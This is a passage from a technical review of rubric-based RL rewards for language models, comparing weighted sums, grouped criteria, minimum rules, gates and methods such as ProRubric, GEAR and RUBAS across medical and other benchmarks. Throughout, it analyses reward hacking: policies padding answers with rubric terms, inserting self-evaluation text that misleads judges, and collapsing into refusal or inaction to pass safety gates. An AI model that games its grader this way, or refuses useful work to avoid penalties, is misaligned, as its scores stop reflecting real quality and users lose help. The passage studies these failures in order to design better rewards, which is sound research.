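There is little direct evidence that training follows this formula. Policies completed groups that had lacked only one criterion before training more often than groups that had lacked two or more. But the policy trained on the weighted sum showed the same pattern, so it isn't specific to grouping.

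### Editing answers before any training

To measure the incentives without training a policy, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases in ways that resemble what trained policies do, and recorded how each reward changed on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped, same wording | ProRubric | One holistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
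| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 | −1.7 |
| Meet a criterion in part | +2.2 | +1.1 | +3.3 | +0.9 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

A harmless paraphrase moves every reward by about one point, so changes of that size mean little. The weighted sum rises a lot when an answer names an item and barely changes when the key advice is removed, so an answer with both edits scores higher than the original. A needless test does not lower the reward because the rubrics contain no criterion against it.

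As the researchers predicted, grouping the criteria verbatim stops answers from gaining points for naming items. But it doesn't increase the penalty for deleting the key advice, and even ProRubric deducts only 2.2 points for that. One possible reason is that the untrained model's answers already failed many of the groups, so the deletion couldn't lower their scores on those groups any further. The test supports the claim that easy points become scarcer more strongly than the claim that the central decision becomes decisive.

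ProRubric also still rewards length. In a follow-up on 35 matched medical answers, adding a large amount of correct but unrequested material raised the weighted sum by 41.4 points and the ProRubric reward by 48.8. This helps explain why policies trained with ProRubric still write more than three times as much as the untrained model.

### What the successful variants have in common

The next table shows the training runs that changed the aggregation.

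| Medical run | Appropriateness | Coverage | Answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

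Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that the weighted sum had lost, and the full method recovered 10.8. These gains are large compared with the differences between seeds, and coverage didn't fall.

The failure clauses contributed at most a little. ProRubric scored 0.9 to 4.0 points higher with them on all three seeds. The test was incomplete because the researchers deleted only sentences that matched explicit failure phrases.

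The experiment also doesn't show that strictness is what helps. Results were about the same with partial credit, where the judge rates each group from 0 to 3 instead of passing or failing it. The holistic score, which is Gunjal and colleagues' implicit aggregation, doesn't require any particular criterion to hold, yet it matched ProRubric at 4B and came out slightly ahead at 8B (47.6 versus 45.8, with the weighted sum at 29.5). A single group that must hold as a whole did no better on appropriateness and covered less. The researchers therefore don't claim that an all-or-nothing rule is superior. In all the successful variants, no criterion earns points on its own.

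However, these runs change the judge's task as well as the arithmetic. In the grouped variants, the judge returns a single verdict for each group of criteria, instead of separate verdicts that code then combines with a minimum or product. A judge that considers several criteria together may interpret the answer differently or be less likely to pass it. The researchers didn't isolate the effect of the aggregation rule, which would have required using the same separate verdicts in both runs and combining them by a sum in one and by a minimum within each group in the other.

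The holistic judge may also penalize faults that are not in the rubric. A needless test lowered its score by 4.5 points, although the rubric has no criterion against one. Some of the gain from holistic scoring could come from the judge filling such gaps, which is unrelated to compensation. This objection applies less to verbatim grouping, which took off only 1.4 points for the needless test and still recovered about a third of the loss.

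### Missing criteria and the weighted sum

The researchers present their results as evidence that aggregation causes much of the damage that Mahmoud and colleagues attribute to omissions in rubrics. One of their additional runs suggests that both explanations are partly right. In that run, they kept the weighted sum but added to every rubric the general criterion mentioned earlier, about answering what the user asked. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as with verbatim grouping.

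Combining the repairs worked better than either alone. With the new criterion, ProRubric reached 43.1 and holistic scoring 44.1. The weighted sum and the missing criteria both seem to have contributed to the problem, since regrouping the existing criteria helped, and adding a criterion to the weighted sum helped more than it should have if the sum were the only problem.

The weight of the new criterion probably matters. It equals the rubric's total weight divided by the number of ProRubric groups. For the car-accident rubric that is about 58, which is eight times the average criterion's weight and a fifth of the new total. Ryu and colleagues also added general criteria to a weighted sum, but this had much less effect on their medical test set. The larger weight here is one plausible reason, but the experiments also used different models and outside measures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

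The researchers don't count the criterion as part of their method because its requirements are nearly the same as those of the consensus criteria used for evaluation. This overlap is a fair reason to distrust the size of the gain. The criterion also seems to work mainly by discouraging additions. The training judge failed 54.0% of the untrained model's answers on it. Adding terms from the rubric raised the failure rate to 81.7%, while deleting the answer's key sentence raised it only to 57.1%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the failures among the untrained answers and rated 52.0% of them unwarranted. Apparently, a criterion that the judge applies badly can still help if the judge's mistakes push the policy toward shorter answers.

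### Still worse than the untrained model

None of these reward changes restored appropriateness to the untrained model's 54.1 while keeping most of the policy's gain in coverage. The researchers describe this as a trade-off, since the untrained model meets fewer of the detailed criteria. Rubric-free comparisons don't settle whether the trade-off is worthwhile, because the two judges disagreed. Among medical pairs on which each judge reached a stable decision, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model to ProRubric in 80.2%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 33.1%. Both judges preferred the untrained model to the policy trained on the weighted sum, in 93.6% and 65.7% of pairs, respectively.

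The checks every 50 steps suggest that ProRubric slows the decline more than it prevents it. After 50 steps, the ProRubric policy still scored 50.3, while the weighted-sum policy had dropped to 35.9. By step 300, ProRubric had fallen to 35.3, about where the weighted sum was at step 50, and the weighted sum had fallen to 23.8. ProRubric's lead had shrunk from 14.4 points to 11.5. Nobody has trained it for longer to see where it settles.

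ProRubric combined better with a KL penalty than the weighted sum did. At β = 0.01, ProRubric scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, compared with 27.9 and 27.7 for the weighted sum. Before these runs, the researchers had set targets for ProRubric to lead by at least 10 points at β = 0.005 and at least 5 at β = 0.04. It met the first target with a lead of 11.1 points and narrowly missed the second with a lead of 4.3. At β = 0.04, the penalty kept both policies close to the untrained model.

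### Science, dialogue and writing

The researchers trained separate policies in three other fields. For these comparisons, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used four general criteria instead of the medical ones: whether an answer addresses the main request first, adapts to the user's context, avoids unhelpful or repeated material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows changes from the untrained model and the results of the editing test under the weighted sum.

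| Field | Appropriateness, weighted sum | Appropriateness, ProRubric | Reward for naming an item | Reward for added material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

In dialogue, as in medicine, verbatim grouping and holistic scoring did about as well as ProRubric. In science, those two methods and a run that reworded the criteria one by one but still summed them each recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with ProRubric's average of 7.5. Neither new wording nor a new aggregation rule was enough alone in that domain. The researchers suggest that long lists of substantive requirements overburden the judge unless someone condenses them, but they didn't test this directly. The science rubrics already had graded weights, including some negative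 ones, which hadn't prevented the decline.

In writing, the weighted sum did no harm by this measure and improved the answers considerably. The editing test would not have predicted this, because adding material raises the writing reward almost as much as the medical one. The test would also have ranked science as the safest field, but science lost more than dialogue. The researchers do not explain the writing result. They also note that the fields differ in their rubrics as well as their tasks. The science rubrics average 7.5 criteria, compared with 27 to 32 elsewhere, and four fields are too few to separate the effect of the rubric from that of the task.

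Grouping does worse where users want an exhaustive list. On ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards coverage of the scientific literature, ProRubric scored 61.1 and the weighted sum 62.9. ProRubric scored higher on average across seven benchmarks, 46.9 to 45.6.

### How much depends on the judge

All the appropriateness scores come from language models, and they differ a lot from one model to another:

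| Medical run | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Doubao-lite | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.1 | 78.0 | 33.7 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 69.8 | 14.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 73.9 | 22.4 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 77.8 | 21.6 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 78.7 | 20.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 75.9 | 20.3 |

The experiment's most reliable finding is that all three judges scored every changed aggregation above the weighted sum. Their scores otherwise differ. ProRubric gained 10.8 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, but only 6.1 with Doubao-lite and 5.9 with GPT-5.6-luna, which scored the plain grouped version above the full method. By Doubao-lite's scores, holistic scoring and partial credit restored appropriateness almost completely.

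Doubao-lite comes from the same model family as the training judge, so the policy may have learned to exploit weaknesses that the two share. The share of consensus criteria that Doubao-lite passed and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed rose from 27.5% before training to 44–46% after training on the weighted sum. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's grades could also be biased, because it wrote ProRubric's groups and then graded the policies trained on them. When the researchers had Doubao-lite write the groups instead, appropriateness was 38.1, close to the 39.8 of the original run with the same seed. Verbatim grouping changes no wording and holistic scoring uses no groups, so DeepSeek's phrasing could not have improved either result.

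Physicians' verdicts would not have been clear-cut either. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that physicians applying the 34 consensus criteria split on 22.5% of cases overall, 25.8% of those about emergency referrals and 30.0% of those about seeking missing context. They mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. This disagreement makes a difference of two or three points between variants hard to interpret, but it is unlikely to explain a fall of 28 points.

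The experiment also covers a narrow range of training conditions. Both policies were small Qwen3 models answering a single message, and every reward came from one judge, Doubao-mini. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with five judges on medical and science rubrics and found that the choice of judge alone made scores vary substantially. Grouping might help less with a judge that handles separate criteria more accurately than Doubao-mini, and a weaker judge might not reliably apply a paragraph-long group description.

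## Minimum rules, gates and vetoes

The clinical experiment did not show whether strict aggregation itself helps, which is easier to test when code combines the judge's separate verdicts. In the boiler example, a minimum rule ranked the honest answer above both exploits, which no set of weights could do. Training experiments from 2026 have been less favorable to such rules. In two that compared hard rules with a weighted sum on the same rubrics, the hard rules scored lower on average. In one of the two, a softer rule that only reduces credit scored higher than both the hard rules and the weighted sum.

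### How the rules differ

Suppose the judge scores a response from 0 to 1 on each of *k* criteria, and let *s<sub>j</sub>* be the score on criterion *j*. The minimum, the product and the soft minimum combine all the scores:

$$r_{\min}=\min_j s_j,\qquad r_{\text{prod}}=\prod_{j=1}^{k}s_j,\qquad r_{\text{soft}}=-\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}e^{-\kappa s_j}\right)$$

The constant κ determines how strict the soft minimum is. When κ is near zero, the soft minimum is close to the ordinary average, and as κ increases, it approaches the minimum. An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if every score reaches a pass mark and 0 otherwise. When the judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, the minimum, the product and the all-or-nothing reward are identical.

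A gate tests only the criteria that the developer marks as essential, and a weighted sum then scores the responses that pass:

$$r_{\text{gate}}=m\cdot\frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here *m* is 1 if the response passes every essential criterion and 0 if it fails any. A veto, like the one in *Rubric Anchors*, is a gate that closes when a response does something forbidden.

The table applies these rules to the three answers about the boiler. H, the honest answer, scores 0.6 on all four criteria. E1 is padded and scores 0.2 on stating a decision, while E2 is confidently wrong and scores 0.2 on accuracy. In this example κ is 5, the pass mark is 0.5, and the gate applies to the decision and accuracy criteria.

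| Rule | H (honest) | E1 (padded) | E2 (confident, wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Soft minimum | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| All-or-nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate, then equal weights | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The product ranks the padded answer first because a response can make up for a low score if its other scores are higher by a large enough factor. E1 has only a third of H's score on decision, but its other scores are 1.67, 1.5 and 1.5 times as high. These multiply to 3.75, which more than offsets the factor of 3. The product fully prevents this compensation only when a score is zero.

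The rules also differ in which improvements they reward. Under the minimum rule, only the worst criterion counts, and when several tie for worst, as they do for H, improving just one of them earns nothing. The soft minimum spreads the incentive over more criteria, but for E1 about 93% of it still falls on stating a decision. Under the product, a small gain on that criterion raises E1's reward five times as much as the same gain on accuracy. An all-or-nothing reward gives no credit until the response passes every criterion. A gate has the same drawback for essential criteria, but once a response passes them, improving on any criterion can raise its reward.

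Combining rewards as a logical "and" predates most rubric-based training. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, converted each reward model's score into the log-probability that a response is good in the respect that model scores, then added the results. Adding log-probabilities multiplies the probabilities, so the sum is the log-probability that the response is good in every respect, assuming independence. A harmful response can't make up for the harm by being very helpful, because no probability exceeds 1.

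### Several criteria or several judges

A minimum rule can also take the lowest of several assessments of a single criterion, as in *MetaRubric*. This protects against judge errors, but if a weighted sum then combines the criteria, a high score on one can still offset a low score on another.

Suppose three judges each wrongly accept an unmet criterion 20% of the time and wrongly reject a met one 5% of the time, and their errors are independent. Taking the lowest of the three verdicts cuts wrong acceptances to 0.8% but raises wrong rejections to 14.3%. If the reward is also the minimum over 20 criteria, a perfect answer would need 60 favorable verdicts and would get them all only 4.6% of the time.

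### What judge errors do to a strict rule

Even with a single judge, a strict rule rejects many good answers. If the judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each criterion that an answer meets, a perfect answer passes all 4 criteria of a short rubric 81% of the time, but all 20 criteria of a longer one only 36% of the time. Under a weighted sum, the same answer would earn 0.95 on average, regardless of the rubric's length.

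A rate of 5% may be too low. In the medical tests of Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B disagreed with the reference panel on 7.9% of criteria before training. It wrongly passed 4.8% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 3.1%. The wrong rejections were about 11% of the criteria that the panel considered met. At that rate, a perfect answer would pass every criterion in a set of 20 about one time in ten.

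A strict rule is, however, very good at rejecting flawed answers. If the judge wrongly accepts an unmet criterion 20% of the time, an answer with three unmet criteria passes all three only 0.8% of the time. On a 20-criterion rubric, it must also pass the 17 criteria it does meet, so its chance of a reward falls to 0.3%. A perfect answer is about 107 times as likely to get the reward. With a weighted sum, the perfect answer would average 0.95 and the flawed one 0.84.

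Training can still be slow under a selective rule. If one response in a group of eight is perfect and the other seven each miss three criteria, a strict rule gives all eight zero about 63% of the time, and GRPO then gets no training signal from the group.

These calculations assume that the verdicts are independent. That assumption fails when one passage misleads the judge about the whole answer, as self-evaluation such as "all instructions are followed" can. Suppose one flawed answer in ten contains text that misleads the judge on every criterion, and in the rest the judge wrongly accepts 11% of unmet criteria. The overall rate of wrong acceptance is still 20%, but an answer with three unmet criteria now passes all three about 10% of the time instead of 0.8%. An answer with ten unmet criteria passes nearly as often, so adding criteria hardly helps. Training then makes the misleading text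 more common because it is rewarded. If the text misleads the judge well enough on every criterion, no reasonable aggregation rule can stop it, as the invented safety standard in the boiler example showed.

A strict rule also rejects fewer good answers when grading errors are correlated across criteria. If all the wrong rejections fall on the same 5% of perfect answers, the other 95% pass, however long the rubric is. Figures that assume independent errors can therefore overstate both how many good answers a strict rule rejects and how well it keeps out bad ones.

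*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Huawei, contains some evidence of both effects. After training, its judge gave the right verdict on 95.0% of criteria for ordinary answers. It got every criterion right for 87.3% of answers, slightly more than the 85% expected if errors were independent and each question had about three criteria. Before training, the judge was right on 71.7% of criteria and on every criterion for 51.9% of answers, compared with an expected 35%. Some of the gap arises because the number of criteria varies between questions, but the errors probably clustered too.

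Yu and colleagues also tested the judge on 1,000 deliberately bad answers. It gave undeserved credit on 1.5% of criteria for off-topic answers, 5.6% for plausible wrong ones, and 18.0% for answers designed to fool it. A developer who estimates the judge's error rate from ordinary answers could badly overestimate how well a gate will work during training.

### A gate on essential criteria

The same study used a gate to train Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that answers questions about images. Each criterion is either essential or additional. Where possible, a language model extracts a value from the response and code checks it against the correct one. Otherwise a judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1. With *s̃<sub>k</sub>* as the adjusted score on criterion *k*, the reward is

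$$r=m_{\text{content}}\cdot m_{\text{format}}\cdot\sum_k w_k\tilde s_k$$

Yu and colleagues added the content gate, *m*<sub>content</sub>, because high scores on additional criteria could offset a failure on an essential one in a plain weighted sum. The gate is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. A response can still earn a reward if it only partly meets one essential criterion. The format gate, *m*<sub>format</sub>, is also 0 when a response repeats itself endlessly or mixes languages.

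Whether a response passes the gate depends partly on the other responses in its group, because the method first rescales the scores on each criterion within the group. If every response scores above a threshold but their scores differ, the lowest becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. For example, if a response transcribes two essential passages with 92% accuracy and every other response in its group does better on both, its two scores become 0.5 and its reward is zero.

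The stretching can also reward an answer that failed an essential requirement. With a threshold of 0.5, if the raw scores in a group run from 0.1 to 0.4, the stretching raises the best response to 0.5, which counts as partly meeting the criterion. This does preserve a training signal on hard questions.

The untrained model averaged 73.5 on 15 benchmarks. Training on three datasets raised this to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 with a reward for the final answer alone, and to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 with the full rubric method. Scores also held up for longer with the rubric method during the 1,000 training steps. But Yu and colleagues didn't run the method without the gate, so the gain could come from the finer criteria or the stretching rather than the gate.

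Removing the code that checks answers raised the rate of undeserved credit from 18.0% to 21.2% on adversarial answers, and from 11.5% to 15.1% on answers that never reached a conclusion. In one example, the question asked which part of a power plant uses coal and water to make steam. The response described "the main heat exchange vessel" at length without naming the boiler. The judge gave it full credit, but the extraction step found no answer, so the code gave it zero. Code checks like this make a gate safer because they reduce the number of bad answers that get through by mistake.

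### Reducing credit when a prerequisite fails

A gate on the whole reward discards all credit when one essential criterion fails. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead reduces credit only for the criteria that depend on the failed one. Before training starts, its method, GEAR, uses a language model to mark which criteria depend on which others. In one example, the first criterion is to explain that a potassium level of 3.9 is normal. A second criterion, to conclude that low potassium probably didn't cause the symptoms, makes little sense without the first.

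If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the judge's score on criterion *i*, GEAR calculates an adjusted score

$$a_i=p_i\prod_{j\in\text{Pa}(i)}\bigl[1-(1-\lambda_{ji})(1-a_j)\bigr]$$

and puts it into an ordinary weighted sum. Pa(*i*) is the set of criteria that *i* depends on, and λ is the share of credit that survives when one of them fails completely. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the other criterion determines whether criterion *i* applies at all. If the conclusion about potassium scores 0.9 and its strong prerequisite scores 0.1, the adjusted score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9), or 0.25. A hard gate would give 0, and a plain weighted sum would give 0.9.

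Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 350 steps on medical, writing and legal prompts. They ran each condition with three seeds and kept the rubrics, judge and training settings the same. The hard gate in their comparison uses the same dependencies as GEAR but removes all credit when a prerequisite fails.

| Reward | HealthBench | WritingBench | PLawBench (legal) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
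| Weighted sum | 56.7 | 74.1 | 68.4 | 66.4 |
| Weighted sum, prerequisites written into the criteria | | | | 69.9 |
| Hard gate | 54.6 | 72.5 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| GEAR, random dependencies | 55.8 | 73.4 | 67.6 | 65.6 |
| GEAR, same λ for all dependencies | 60.4 | 77.5 | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| GEAR | 62.9 | 79.6 | 75.2 | 72.6 |

Standard deviations between seeds were below one point, so the differences are unlikely to be noise. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave similar results, averaging 66.6 with the weighted sum, 64.1 with the hard gate and 73.9 with GEAR. Random dependencies didn't help, so the benefit comes from withholding the right credit, not from making the reward stricter in general.

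Writing the prerequisites into the criteria, which is a form of tightening, achieved slightly more than half of GEAR's gain. The gain may have been smaller because this creates compound criteria, which judges often pass on partial evidence, though Lv and colleagues didn't examine this.

The hard gate's poor result is evidence against this particular gate more than against gates in general. Even when the judge marked both a dependent criterion and the prerequisite in question as met, the gate kept only 19% of the credit for dependent criteria, presumably because another prerequisite had failed. On 300 hand-labeled cases, the hard gate kept 23% of the legitimate credit and GEAR kept 65%. An average HealthBench rubric has about 11 dependencies, and a manual check suggested that about 8% of the dependencies GEAR's model identifies are invalid, or roughly one per rubric. A hard gate would enforce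 these invalid dependencies in full.

Lv and colleagues also report that GEAR cut misplaced credit by 96.5% compared with the weighted sum. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, since a single failed strong prerequisite always leaves at least 20% of the credit. A cut that large is possible only if nearly all the misplaced credit depended on applicability conditions or on several failed prerequisites at once. The hand-labeled cases show a slightly smaller drop, from 0.082 to 0.010, which is probably more reliable.

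Making GEAR stricter kept reducing misplaced credit but eventually made the answers worse. Raising every λ to the fourth power reduced misplaced credit from 0.0032 to 0.0005 and the average benchmark score from 72.6 to 68.0. A developer who measured only misplaced credit would have chosen the setting with the lower benchmark score.

In blind comparisons, people preferred GEAR's answers to those from the weighted sum in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties, but they judged how well the answers seemed to fit the rubric, not whether the facts were right. The published comparisons leave out the untrained model, so we can't tell from them whether GEAR prevents the loss of quality seen in other medical runs.

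GEAR might create a new exploit because it reduces penalties as well as credit. Suppose a criterion is worth 1 point and is a strong prerequisite for a penalty of 5. A response that meets the criterion and incurs the penalty gets −4, while one that incurs the penalty but fails the criterion gets only −1. A policy could therefore increase its reward by failing the criterion. The earlier proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that raising a score never lowers the reward, and here a higher score on a good criterion can lower the total. None of the published tests checks for this behavior.

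### The minimum rule as a baseline

*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a minimum rule and a veto as baselines for a reweighting method. The method estimates how well the best responses in a group already satisfy each criterion, as a score *P* from 0 to 1. It then multiplies each criterion's weight by approximately (1 − *P*)<sup>2</sup> and rescales the weights to their original total. Before rescaling, a criterion with *P* at 0.9 has its weight multiplied by about 0.01, and one with *P* at 0.5 by about 0.25. Like a soft minimum, this favors weak criteria, but it measures weakness across the group instead of within one response. The reward is still based on weighted sums, so a high score on one criterion can still make up for a low score on another.

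The table shows averages over six benchmarks of writing, dialogue, science and medicine.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 |
| Veto | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
| Minimum rule | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 43.5 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
| Weighted sum, weights from GPT-4o | 43.3 | 58.6 | 66.4 |
| Focal Reward, starting from equal weights | 45.7 | 60.0 | 67.9 |

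Models trained with the minimum rule or the veto scored higher than the untrained models but 2.9 to 5.1 points below those trained with the better weighted sum. Most of the gap came from benchmarks that compare whole answers. For the largest model, the minimum rule was only 1.4 points behind on HealthBench but 14.5 behind on AlpacaEval, where it scored below the untrained model.

Length may account for part of this. Weighted-sum training made the largest model's responses to general prompts about five times as long, and judges tend to prefer longer answers. Huang, Zhao and colleagues don't report answer lengths under the minimum rule. Their main text also describes each strict baseline in a single line, so readers can't easily tell how carefully the baselines were set up.

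The choice of benchmark also affects these comparisons. HealthBench's official score is a weighted sum, which favors policies that collect points across the rubric. The all-or-nothing reward in RIFL had a similar advantage, because its benchmark counted only responses that met every criterion. GEAR's advantage over the weighted-sum reward on HealthBench is more convincing because the benchmark's scoring favored the weighted sum.

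In the *Focal Reward* experiments, Huang, Zhao and colleagues also tried keeping the initial adjusted weights fixed throughout training. The smallest model then averaged 46.0 on the four general benchmarks, compared with 46.1 for equal weights and 48.6 for weights that kept adapting. Adjusting the weights once, based on the model's early weaknesses, therefore did no better than equal weights. These scores don't measure exploits. If the policy learns to fool the judge on a criterion, *P* rises and the method reduces that criterion's weight.

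### Refusal as a way past the gate

If a gate only forbids things, a model can easily pass it by doing very little. A medical answer that names no drug can't give the wrong dose, and a vague answer contains few false claims. The problem is most obvious in safety training, where a model can avoid every unsafe action by refusing all requests.

In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained models that use software tools, such as file managers and payment systems. Their rubric scores a whole sequence of actions from −1 to 1 on helpfulness and on the safety of the tool calls, their inputs and the final response. Some criteria are non-negotiable, and violating one gives a penalty score to its part of the rubric, while the other parts count as usual.

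How much this penalty lowers the reward depends on the weights. Suppose the penalty score is −1, the violation concerns a tool call, and everything else is perfect. For a harmful request, tool safety has half the total weight, so the reward drops from 1 to 0. For a harmless request, helpfulness has most of the weight, so the reward drops only to 0.78. The model can therefore make up for violating a non-negotiable rule much more easily when the request is harmless.

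Judge errors matter less in this design because code checks every criterion except whether a response counts as a refusal. But code can miss exploits too. Loye and colleagues added a penalty for omitting the reasoning before the final response, to stop the policy from skipping it as a shortcut to satisfy the safety constraints.

One of the paper's baselines is an all-or-nothing reward. For a harmful request, the policy earns 1 only if it finishes, refuses and calls no tools. For a harmless one, it must finish and call at least one tool. The table shows the average risk score on four safety benchmarks, where lower is better, and a utility score for calling tools correctly.

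| Reward | Qwen3-8B: risk | Qwen3-8B: utility | GLM-4.7-Flash: risk | GLM-4.7-Flash: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.7 | 83.7 | 37.1 | 68.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 24.2 | 80.8 | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| RUBAS | 15.9 | 79.5 | 28.2 | 71.0 |

Training GLM-4.7-Flash with the all-or-nothing reward produced a policy that repeated text or failed to call tools, and two more seeds gave the same result. This useless policy had a lower risk score than the one trained with RUBAS. Harmful requests made up 85% of the training data, so the reward favored inaction most of the time.

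Strictness may not be the only cause of the collapse. A policy trained on fixed pairs of better and worse responses also collapsed on this model, even though RUBAS's own reward had ranked the pairs. That policy had the lowest risk score, 6.9, and a utility of zero.

The obvious remedy is to require something useful as well as forbid harm. When Loye and colleagues removed the helpfulness part from RUBAS on Qwen3-8B, utility fell by 2.1 points and safety improved slightly. They didn't run RUBAS without the non-negotiable criteria, so the effect of those criteria is unknown.

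### Choosing what to gate

The strongest practical objection to strict rules is that they leave too little to learn from. If 5% of a policy's responses pass every criterion, an all-or-nothing reward gives differing rewards in only 34% of groups of eight responses. At a pass rate of 1%, this falls to 8%. The problem returns late in training, when a pass rate of 95% means that all eight responses pass and earn identical rewards in 66% of groups.

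A gate followed by a weighted sum avoids the late problem, because responses that pass can still earn different scores. It also eases the early problem if the gate covers only a few criteria. In the bicarbonate example, if the gate checked only the dose, an answer could pass without explaining the formula, citing the blood values or describing the severity of the acidosis.

Gating fewer criteria also limits the damage from a badly written one. In a weighted sum, one faulty criterion out of 20 shifts the reward by about a twentieth. But if a criterion that no response can meet is used as a gate, every response gets zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. A gate that requires something false is worse. If the criterion that gave full marks for a "0.0%" chance of ivermectin working had been a gate, only answers with that error could have earned a reward.

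Yu and colleagues reduce this risk by having several models propose criteria and keeping those that most of the models agree on. When a trustworthy reference answer exists, they also check it against every essential criterion and treat any criterion it fails as wrong or unnecessary. Developers can't run this check on open questions without reference answers, where rubrics are most useful.

A gate also fails if the judge passes requirements that an answer only partly meets. A single essential criterion such as "recommends urgent evaluation, imaging of both regions and no food or drink" relies on the judge to check all three parts. Asking for three separate verdicts and combining them in code makes it harder for the judge to overlook a part, but each extra verdict is another chance to reject a good answer. If each verdict wrongly rejects 5% of good answers, splitting one criterion into three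 raises the share of good answers rejected from 5% to 14%. Splitting is therefore worthwhile only if the judge passes incomplete answers often enough to justify rejecting more good ones.
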